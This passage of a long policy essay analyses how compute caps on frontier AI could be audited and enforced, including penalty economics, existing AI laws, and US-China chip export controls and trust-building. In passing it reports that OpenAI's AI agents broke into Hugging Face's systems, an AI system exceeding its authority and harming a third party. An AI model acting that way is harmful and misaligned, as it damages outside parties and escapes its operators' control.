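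Rival states are unlikely to accept each other's national agencies as inspectors, so an agreement between them would need joint or international ones. The IAEA answers to many governments, as the League of Nations commissioner in Austria did, but a state can refuse particular inspectors. Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in 2023.

International inspectors also pose the greatest risk of leaks to a foreign government. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A state that remembered this might allow foreign inspectors to count chips but refuse to show them job logs.

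### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Critics of AI regulation see the same pattern in AI, where the heads of large companies are proposing the institutions that would supervise them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation funded by the American brokerages it supervises under government oversight. According to Lawfare, the White House soon began reviewing a version of the idea, and Amodei proposed an agency modelled on the FAA.

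A compute cap could help the largest companies even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a challenger has 100,000 H100-equivalents and uses 90% of them for research, while company A uses 64% of its million. A then has about seven times as much research compute. If both were capped at 15%, A would keep 150,000 chips on capabilities and the challenger 15,000, so A would have ten times as much. The challenger would also pay more for its audit relative to its size.

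Rasser responds to the capture objection by saying that having no institution is worse. He argues that in June a private company's unverified claims led directly to government action, which is what people fear from capture. That is a good argument for an agency, but it doesn't show that large companies should write its rules.

Exempting small companies would answer more of the objection. If the cap did not apply to fleets of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the challenger would keep 90,000 chips on research and A's advantage would fall to less than twofold. The rule would have to count companies under common ownership as one, or A could split into ten exempt companies.

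### A worked model

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. The example below applies those three requirements to a compute cap, with safeguards taken from Gujarat.

A national agency keeps a list of qualified teams and assigns one to each company by lot every two years. A company can object to a team because of a conflict of interest, but not because of the team's past findings.

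Companies pay for the audits through a common pool, in proportion to the number of chips they own. If the audits cost $500 million a year and the companies own ten million H100-equivalents, the levy is $50 a year per H100-equivalent, less than 0.2% of what an H100 cost in 2025.

The checking team works inside the company, where it reads the job logs, purchase records and rental contracts and speaks to any employee it asks for. The raw records stay in the building.

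The team sends its full report to the agency and publishes the share of compute spent on capabilities and any request the company refused. The company can redact research methods but not that share or the verdict.

A second team re-examines a random 10% of the jobs that the first team accepted as unrelated to capabilities. If the first team ignored 30 mislabelled jobs, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 96%. If it ignored only five, the chance is 41%, so this check is much better at exposing a dishonest auditor than an occasional mistake.

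**Dismissal.** Only the agency can remove a team, and it must publish its reasons.

The shortage of auditors would be the hardest part to fix. If a lottery has only three or four organisations to choose from, a company has a good idea of who will arrive, and auditors who hope to work for A or B later may go easy on both. The agency could start by paying for training and barring auditors from joining a company for, say, two years after examining it. The agency would also need protection from the president, since a government that wanted a faster race could weaken every audit by replacing the agency's head.

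## What penalty would make breaking the cap unprofitable?

If an auditor finds that company A has exceeded its cap, A has to lose more than it gained, or its rivals will conclude that cheating is profitable. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how much A could gain and how likely it is to get caught.

### The basic condition

The economist Gary Becker applied ordinary reasoning about costs and benefits to crime in a 1968 article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In his account, people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money elsewhere. Offenders don't need unusual motives, because their costs and benefits may simply differ from other people's. If a company gains G by cheating and pays a fine F with probability p, the fine deters it when

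p × F > G.

Suppose A has an annual turnover of $70 billion and the maximum fine is 3% of that, or $2.1 billion. The gains in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows what a secret research programme would be worth.

| Gain from cheating | Chance of detection needed with a $2.1 billion fine | Fine needed if the chance of detection is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 billion** | At least 48% | $10 billion (14% of turnover) |
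| **$5 billion** | No chance is high enough | $50 billion (71% of turnover) |

In the second row, A would still be $2.9 billion ahead if it were certain to pay the fine.

The condition assumes that A keeps its gain after paying. If the regulator can also take back the gain, the condition becomes p × (F + G) > G, and the same $2.1 billion fine deters a violation worth $5 billion when detection is at least 71% likely. A partial precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order that made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A regulator could similarly order A to delete a model it had trained above the cap, but A's researchers would still remember what they had learned.

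The calculation has to use the chance of detecting the violation at any point while it lasts. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching A each month, they have a 72% chance of catching it within a year. A breach that gives A what it wants after one month is much harder to deter, because inspectors have only a 10% chance of catching it by then.

Mistaken fines weaken deterrence too, because a company that might be fined anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors fine a cheating company 60% of the time and an honest one 15% of the time, cheating raises A's risk of a fine by only 45 percentage points. With the $2.1 billion fine, that adds an expected $945 million, which is too little to deter cheating that gains A $1 billion. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on verification, observes that both sides want to avoid false alarms.

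An enormous fine may not make up for poor detection. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment does. We would expect this if offenders like risk, because a small chance of a huge loss then deters them less than a large chance of a moderate one. An AI company betting on winning a race may be that kind of offender, and it may also be unable to pay a $50 billion fine.

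### When the inspector also has a choice

So far we have treated the chance of detection as fixed, like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas. But police patrol less when drivers stop speeding. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls ignoring such responses the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone on his island.

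Suppose an inspection costs the agency $10 million and reveals any breach, and catching a breach is worth $100 million to the agency. It will inspect only if it thinks A is more than 10% likely to be cheating. A could gain $1 billion by cheating and faces a $2.1 billion fine if caught, so it will cheat only if the chance of inspection is below 48%. If A always complied, the agency would stop inspecting and A would start to cheat, which would lead the agency to inspect again and A to stop. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with A cheating 10% of the time and the agency inspecting 48% of the time.

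If the fine doubles to $4.2 billion, A stops cheating at first. The agency finds nothing and cuts back until the chance of an inspection falls to 24%, at which point A is willing to cheat again. In the new equilibrium A still cheats 10% of the time, so the larger fine has halved inspection and left cheating unchanged. Tsebelis shows that rewards for obeying the law have the same effect. Neither side needs to be a skilled strategist, because they reach the same equilibrium if each simply switches to whatever has worked better.

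The size of the fine still matters. If A could gain $5 billion by cheating, it would always cheat under a $2.1 billion fine, so raising the fine above $5 billion would help. The result also assumes that a larger fine doesn't make the agency more eager to collect it. If catching a breach became worth $200 million to the agency, A would cheat only 5% of the time. Halving the cost of an inspection would also reduce cheating to 5%, which is a good reason to spend money on developing cheaper monitoring.

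The agency can do better by announcing its inspection rate and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Michael Maschler's 1966 result. If the agency commits to the inspection rate it would have chosen anyway, the company complies as long as inspections remain. In the example, A is indifferent between cheating and complying at 48%, so promising to inspect at a 49% rate gives it a reason to comply. Cheating falls from 10% to zero with almost no extra inspections. A larger fine is then useful again, because with $4.2 billion at stake the agency needs to promise only about 25%.

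But once A obeys, inspectors will find nothing, and the agency will be tempted to skip inspections and save its $10 million. As with the central bank, the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. If a public lottery picked the inspection dates, everyone could see whether the agency was keeping its promise. A budget fixed by law would also remove some of the temptation.

Another weakness of a fixed quota is that the company can count the visits. If an agreement allowed three inspections a year and the inspectors had used them all by June, A could cheat safely until January. A separate 25% chance of inspection each month would also average three a year, but A could never be sure that no more were coming.

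### What existing laws would cost a cheat

No law yet caps the compute that a company may use for capabilities, so A could not be fined simply for going over 20%. But existing AI laws show how large a fine legislators have been willing to set.

| Law | Maximum fine | What it could cost company A |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $2.1 billion |
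| **California's SB 53** | $1 million per violation | $26 million for a year of false fortnightly reports |
| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $76 million for the same reports |
| **California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024** | 10% of the cost of the compute, then 30% | $100 million, then $300 million, on a $1 billion training run |

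The state figures assume that compute reports are part of the safety frameworks the two states' laws require and that each false report counts as a separate violation. Even so, neither state's fines would deter a developer that stood to gain $1 billion by breaking the cap.

The European fine applies to developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, at ai-act-law.eu, also lists giving misleading information and refusing access to a model as grounds for the fine. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost the company more than the fine. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies sell in Europe, so it might not cover a research model that A kept to itself.

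SB 53 could indirectly penalize breaking a compute cap. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that a large developer can incur the penalty by failing to follow its own safety framework. If A wrote a 20% ceiling into its framework, exceeding it would be a violation, but the fine would be low. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also exempted false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, which may protect generous labelling of borderline research.

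The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that penalties under the vetoed SB 1047 rose with the cost of the compute. That formula suits a cap better than a flat fine, which gives a company that has already broken the cap no reason to stop, since the fine is the same however large the breach.

### Making executives liable

Moving compute reports from SB 53 frameworks into financial disclosures, as Larsen and Dean propose, would put executives at greater personal risk. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Investors can also sue over false statements that affected the value of their shares. False statements about how an AI company uses compute, its largest expense, would probably qualify.

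Prison is a useful threat because the company can't take the punishment for the executive. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive knew the report was false, and a research team may have mislabelled its jobs without telling anyone. These laws also punish false reports to investors, not breaches of the cap, so if A openly reported that it had used 30%, it would need to face some other penalty.

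### Taking away chips instead of money

A company that cares more about winning than about profit may break the cap and pay any fine. The regulator could instead take away research time. Suppose secret research would put A two months ahead, and the penalty is a six-month halt to its capabilities research. Cheating then sets A back on average if the chance of detection is above one third, however rich A is.

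The halt has to come before A's secret research produces a system that can do the rest of the work on a few chips. After that, six months without its main clusters may not matter. This is a reason to set the cap well below the level anyone considers dangerous.

Cutting off a company's supply of new chips is a slower penalty, but a severe one. If fleets keep growing 3.3-fold a year, a company that can't buy chips for a year will end up with a fleet less than a third the size of a rival's that started out equal. All the suppliers would have to take part, since a company like Anthropic buys from several. The regulator could also withdraw a data centre's licence, or have its electricity cut off if the site doesn't generate its own power.

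Switching off the whole company would also punish its customers, who may include hospitals or government departments. Halting only the chips used for capabilities would be a smaller but more believable penalty. Inspectors could check the halt with power meters if A had to turn those chips off.

### Would the enforcer go through with it?

A company also considers whether the government will back down. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that the government will collect the $2.1 billion penalty, detection has to be at least 95% likely to deter A from breaking the cap for a $1 billion gain. The EU has never collected a fine for an excessive deficit, so its members could reasonably put their chance of paying one close to zero.

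Governments can be tempted to back down from very large penalties, as the United States did with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE because it had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea and then misled the department about disciplining the staff involved. Without American parts, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump, who was in trade talks with China, then said he wanted to get the company back into business. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow, which the United States could take if ZTE broke the rules again.

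ZTE still suffered a substantial penalty, but the ban was so damaging that the government lifted it after three months. An AI company with millions of American customers could expect more sympathy than ZTE received.

An automatic penalty makes it harder for the government to back down, because it has to act to stop the penalty. A compute regulator could copy the acid rain programme, in which the fine is due without anyone demanding it. Suppose A exceeds its ceiling by 30,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or about 263 million chip-hours. At $20 per chip-hour, ten times an assumed rental price of $2, A would owe $5.3 billion. A larger breach would bring a larger fine.

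The regulator could collect the penalty more easily if A had deposited the money in advance. The deposit is a hostage in Williamson's sense, and an independent trustee would have to hold it so that the government could neither waive the penalty nor invent a breach to get the money. The equivalent for research is a licence that expires every three months unless an inspector certifies that A is under the cap, so keeping the inspector out would stop the research. The snapback clause in the Iran deal also made the penalty the default.

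But automatic rules need accurate measurements. If audits can be wrong by six percentage points, a fine that began at 20.1% would penalize many honest companies, while one that began at 26% would let A use 60,000 extra chips without penalty. I would make small penalties automatic and allow a quick appeal before a long halt, which would take effect unless the appeal succeeded by a fixed date. Whoever certifies the numbers needs the same protection as the auditors, because lobbyists would then focus on that person.

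### What Congress might pass

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 but have not settled on an AI bill. The leading proposals listed in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but not a numerical compute cap.

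Some bills would let the government halt AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". That standard covers an emergency, but not a company using 23% of its compute for research instead of 20%. The president can also dismiss the Secretary at will.

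Other proposals are stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

President Trump can veto any of these, and he recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that many proposals will fail before the 2028 election, partly because Democrats disagree about licensing and liability, and that chip export controls and children's online safety measures are the most likely to pass. Supporters could also attach a measure to an essential bill, such as the annual defence bill. Congress is now much less likely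 to override state AI laws, so the small fines in California and New York will probably remain the main American penalties for a while.

Congress can make lying about compute risky without passing a law. Wiblin suggests that committees ask company staff under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. A witness who knowingly gave a false figure could face up to five years in prison. Wiblin doubts such workarounds will be enough, and thinks another shock at least as serious as the Hugging Face attack would probably be needed to win over Trump or produce a majority that could overrule him.

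### Penalties between states

If a state breaks a compute agreement, no court can fine it, so the other members have to impose the penalty themselves and bear some of its cost. Economic sanctions are the usual choice, but their record is poor. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 twentieth-century cases. Robert Pape re-examined those successes in 1997 and accepted only five. Both counts exclude cases where the threat of sanctions alone was enough.

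A chip embargo would damage a state's AI industry more directly. But the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and it can't threaten to withhold chips it doesn't sell. An agreement that allowed some sales would give China something to lose. An embargo also works slowly against a state that has stockpiled chips or can make its own. China could make a comparable threat because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need.

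The harshest proposed penalty is sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain control over the others by building superintelligence, its rivals can disable the project. They might start by spying on it and covertly corrupting its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

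Sabotage destroys the gain from breaking the cap, so under Becker's condition it can be a large enough penalty to deter almost any violation. But the rival has to find the project in time and do lasting damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI company that loses a training run to sabotage can often restart it from a saved copy.

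The main objection is that such attacks could escalate into war. A state whose data centres are under attack may not know whether the attacker will stop there, and two nuclear powers could each feel forced to respond. The danger is greatest if they disagree about which projects justify an attack. They might disagree because AI research advances gradually, with no obvious equivalent of a missile launch.

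Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states can reduce this risk by preparing for it. They want governments to make clear in advance which steps would follow which provocations, and to develop cyberattacks so they don't have to rely on bombs. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, and using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones. They argue more broadly that a state that feared permanent domination would consider sabotage anyway, so both sides are safer if they understand the threat beforehand.

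These measures would probably make an attack less dangerous, but governments would still have to judge when one is justified. A threat to attack is believable against a secret project that might soon overpower everyone else, but not against a state whose companies have gone from 20% to 23%, because no sensible government would risk a war over that. A compute agreement would need milder penalties for breaches like this, such as delaying chip deliveries or letting the other side raise its own cap by the same amount.

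Threats of attack also make states less willing to accept inspection, as they have in Iran. A state whose rival threatens to attack data centres will want to hide or protect its own. This lowers the chance of detecting a violation, and every other penalty depends on detection.

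## How could the United States and China begin without trust?

To verify a compute limit, the United States and China would each have to open data centres to inspectors it doesn't fully control, and neither is close to doing so. American chip policy has changed direction repeatedly since January 2025, so Beijing has little reason to rely on it. American officials suspect that Chinese companies have secretly obtained large numbers of restricted chips.

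### Why Beijing doubts American promises

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced American chips most of them could buy. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. When the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, the department acknowledged that the rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

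The United States reversed its policy within four months on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to satisfy earlier American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the chip there without a licence. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

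In late September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries they owned at least half of. Liu (2025) reported that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies. Six weeks later, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs the department's export controls, suspended the change until 9 November 2026.

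Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Conditions in the Federal Register limited a supplier's shipments of a product to China to half the number it shipped to American customers, and required the Chinese buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. The US government would take 25% of the sales, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*.

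Beijing could reasonably conclude from this record that American chip limits depend on revenue, trade bargaining and who is winning arguments inside the administration. A compute agreement would work only if China believed that its access to chips depended instead on whether it complied.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

US export controls mainly covered shipments of hardware, so Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

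A chip's score in these units is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

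The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centres already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent and the supplier reports its shipments every month.

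ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power and about a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would set China's frontier compute back by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore set it back five or six months.

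The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is probably ByteDance. If officials accept loose claims that chips are used only for recommendation, much of the rented compute could stay where it is.

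The government's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The bureau had supported a bill that would give it that power, but Congress has not passed the bill. A data centre that lost its Chinese customers might therefore have a case in court.

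The larger doubt is whether President Trump wants strict enforcement. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Four days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips. Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang on 23 November. The next day the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

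In *Jensen Returns*, Schneider discussed the reversal with two former White House officials. One, Chris McGuire, noticed that the Megaspeed listing lacked a clause extending it to foreign-made goods based on American technology. The other, Peter Harrell, wondered whether the government had promised Nvidia future export licences in exchange for Huang's return. Sinocism's *Trump reinstates Jensen Huang; More measures to stabilize PRC stock market* asks whether Trump will now rescind the rule on rented chips or just ignore it.

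However, Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that Washington is sending more export-control officers to its embassies, and quotes the historian Chris Miller as saying that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make a big difference. Some companies have also started to comply before the deadline. According to ChinaTalk, the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese customers while they work out which ones need approval.

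Beijing reacted angrily. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the rule "runs counter to the common understanding between the two sides", Global News reported. He did not say in his published remarks what that understanding was, so outsiders cannot judge whether Washington broke it. A written agreement would at least have shown what each side had promised.

Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, blamed the rule on American domestic pressure and struggles between government departments. Rush Doshi, who advised President Biden on China, also thinks the Huang affair caused it. If they are right, nothing China did about its own AI development that month would have prevented the rule.

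### Why Washington doubts China

American suspicion rests largely on chips that went missing. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China. The Megaspeed affair has since led Singapore to investigate possible false export declarations and Malaysia to investigate whether companies re-exported chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

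This evidence shows that Chinese companies can obtain and hide chips on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would break a compute agreement, because China never agreed to the American embargo, and renting chips abroad was generally legal until November.

Americans would learn more from a broken promise. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies noticed fewer Chinese attacks for a time, but by 2018 senior American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement, which China denied. Neither side could settle the matter because there were no inspectors and no agreed way to establish who was behind an attack.

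Americans also worry that Chinese assets can easily change hands. After Washington blacklisted Huawei, the company sold its phone brand Honor to a group of buyers that included the Chinese government, and Honor stayed off the blacklist. Under a compute cap, a company could similarly transfer its research chips to an owner that inspectors had not registered. China would have the same worry about classified American data centres, because foreign inspectors would be very unlikely to get access to them.

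### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom noted that they had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

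Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, though Beijing would have only Washington's word for it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued for such exchanges in July. China already requires companies to register and test their models, so its regulators have practical experience that American officials lack.

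Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the rule on rented chips. Trump said afterwards that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying in an interview that the leaders had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Chinese state media reported that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's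 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise.

The two governments have announced nothing that limits computing power or gives inspectors access to chips. But they now have officials assigned to discuss AI, who could negotiate a first trial.

### Making restraint visible

One country could slow down first and let the other watch. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union could check this itself, because radioactive debris drifts across borders. Within two months, the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests.

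A company that switches chips from research to serving customers leaves no physical evidence, so an American slowdown would have to come with some other proof. Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project want American companies to publish compute reports, which would provide some. China could not inspect the records behind the reports, but if they were part of the companies' financial disclosures, Beijing would know that executives risked prison for lying to investors.

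mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down by itself, since only American companies can currently produce a frontier model. ChinaTalk's earlier estimate, that Chinese developers copy much of what American ones do, suggests that a modest slowdown would not cost the United States its lead. It would work best as an opening move if China also preferred a slower race and mainly feared American cheating. If China simply wanted to win, it would welcome the slowdown and carry on, and Washington would have learned this at the price of part of its lead.

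### Trying out inspections where little is at stake

The two countries could also test inspection tools before agreeing to any limits. The engineering firm Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. Their governments had signed a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

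In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and the following month Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured placing a cable in a hole near the bomb and estimated the explosion's size from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred to measure the waves that travelled through the ground. Each side could compare both methods on its own territory and its rival's. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with new inspection rules.

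A compute trial could start with a rack of H200s in each country. Chinese companies can buy that chip legally, and Kimpson has used a power probe to detect training on one. The racks could stand in universities and hold only public models, so that neither side would expose a valuable secret. Amodo suggests several claims that inspectors might check, including that a set of chips is answering requests rather than training. Engineers from each country would try to hide training from the other country's monitors, and the two teams would publish how often each succeeded.

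These trials could help a country cheat, because an engineer who knows what a power monitor detects may be able to disguise a training run. The nuclear trials mostly lacked this drawback, since a scientist could not use knowledge of how the cable worked to make a large explosion look small. The trial would also show only that the tools worked on a rack that its owner was willing to open, not that either country would admit inspectors to its best data centres.

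### How small should the first steps be?

Thomas Schelling observed that two parties who don't trust each other can divide a large exchange into small ones. Each then risks little in testing the other's good faith, and neither wants to lose the rest of the exchange by cheating early.

Suppose a Chinese company and an American one each have a million chips and agree to cut capabilities compute from 64% to 20%. They make each cut at the same time, and an inspector then checks the result. The inspector's estimate can be wrong by up to six percentage points, the margin Larsen and Dean hope for in audits of American companies. The table shows how far one company would have cut before it learned that the other had cut nothing.

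| Size of each cut | Cuts needed to reach 20% | Honest company's cut when it discovers the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **44 points** | 1 | 440,000 chips |
| **11 points** | 4 | 110,000 chips |
| **4 points** | 11 | 80,000 chips, after two cuts |
| **1 point** | 44 | 70,000 chips, after seven cuts |

Replacing one large cut with four smaller ones removes three-quarters of the risk. Dividing the cuts further helps much less, because the inspector can't detect a gap of six points or less. It also takes more time, and a deal that needed 44 rounds of inspection might not finish before AI had changed the reason for it. Better inspection would reduce the risk more than even smaller cuts would.

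The steps must also seem fair. According to an IFP estimate cited by ChinaTalk, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If both sides cut by ten percentage points, the American developers would move 16 times as many chips, but the ratio would stay the same. China may refuse to freeze a gap that large, and the United States is unlikely to accept a deal that closes it.

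The two countries could instead make different kinds of concessions. The Commerce Department has not stated how it will decide on licences for rented compute, so it could approve them more readily for data centres that allow joint monitoring. Chinese companies would get back some of the compute they lost in November, and inspectors would see how they used it. Beijing would probably object to having to make a concession for access its companies used to have. H200s look like a weaker incentive, because Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

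### Promises that lapse unless renewed

The trade truce between the two countries already works this way. It began in November 2025 for a one-year term. Trump and Xi extended it in September 2026 by two months, to January 2027, and in Shenzhen they agreed to maintain it. Neither country had to trust the other for long, and each could still withdraw. But the truce did not prevent Washington from issuing the November rule.

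A six-month compute limit would reduce what each side could lose, but it would also change less. Companies would have little reason to cancel chips due to arrive after the limit expired, so the race could resume at a faster pace when the agreement ended.

Inspections could last longer than the cap. If the cap lapsed after six months but inspectors stayed for another six, each government could see whether the other was racing before deciding what to do. The Iran deal shows the danger of losing limits and inspections at about the same time. A short term suits a trial of inspection tools or a freeze on a few sites, but a cap meant to change how many chips companies buy needs a longer term.

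### If Washington refuses to slow down

After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He would probably see any Chinese proposal for a cap as an attempt to catch up. At Shenzhen he again rejected rules that would "control or stifle" the technology.

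A cap between the two countries is therefore unlikely while Trump keeps to that position, possibly until January 2029. A joint trial of inspection tools would not slow any American company, so he could accept one without changing his mind. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that time was what AI safety most lacked, and that the two countries could help create it. A trial would not create time directly, but it would let a later agreement start sooner, provided that AI systems had not already taken over most of the research by then.

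### Can they start before the hardware is ready?

Ansari's estimates imply that chips with built-in controls will not be common before late 2031. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need to wait for these chips. Inspectors could read digital records, work beside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the machines by hand. The article claims that these inspections would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

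That is plausible for a large run in a declared building, but the inspectors would learn far more than they would from a power probe. They would still see nothing in an undeclared building. Beijing might let them into a commercial data centre but not near one that its military used.

Some supporters of a slowdown would accept these gaps at first. They want a rough interim deal soon, so that engineers can build better tools while it is in force. MIRI's researchers also propose reaching their full agreement in stages. A rough deal would need an easily checked rule, such as keeping a given number of chips switched off. It could not enforce a fine distinction between safety research and capabilities research.

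### What would survive a change of government?

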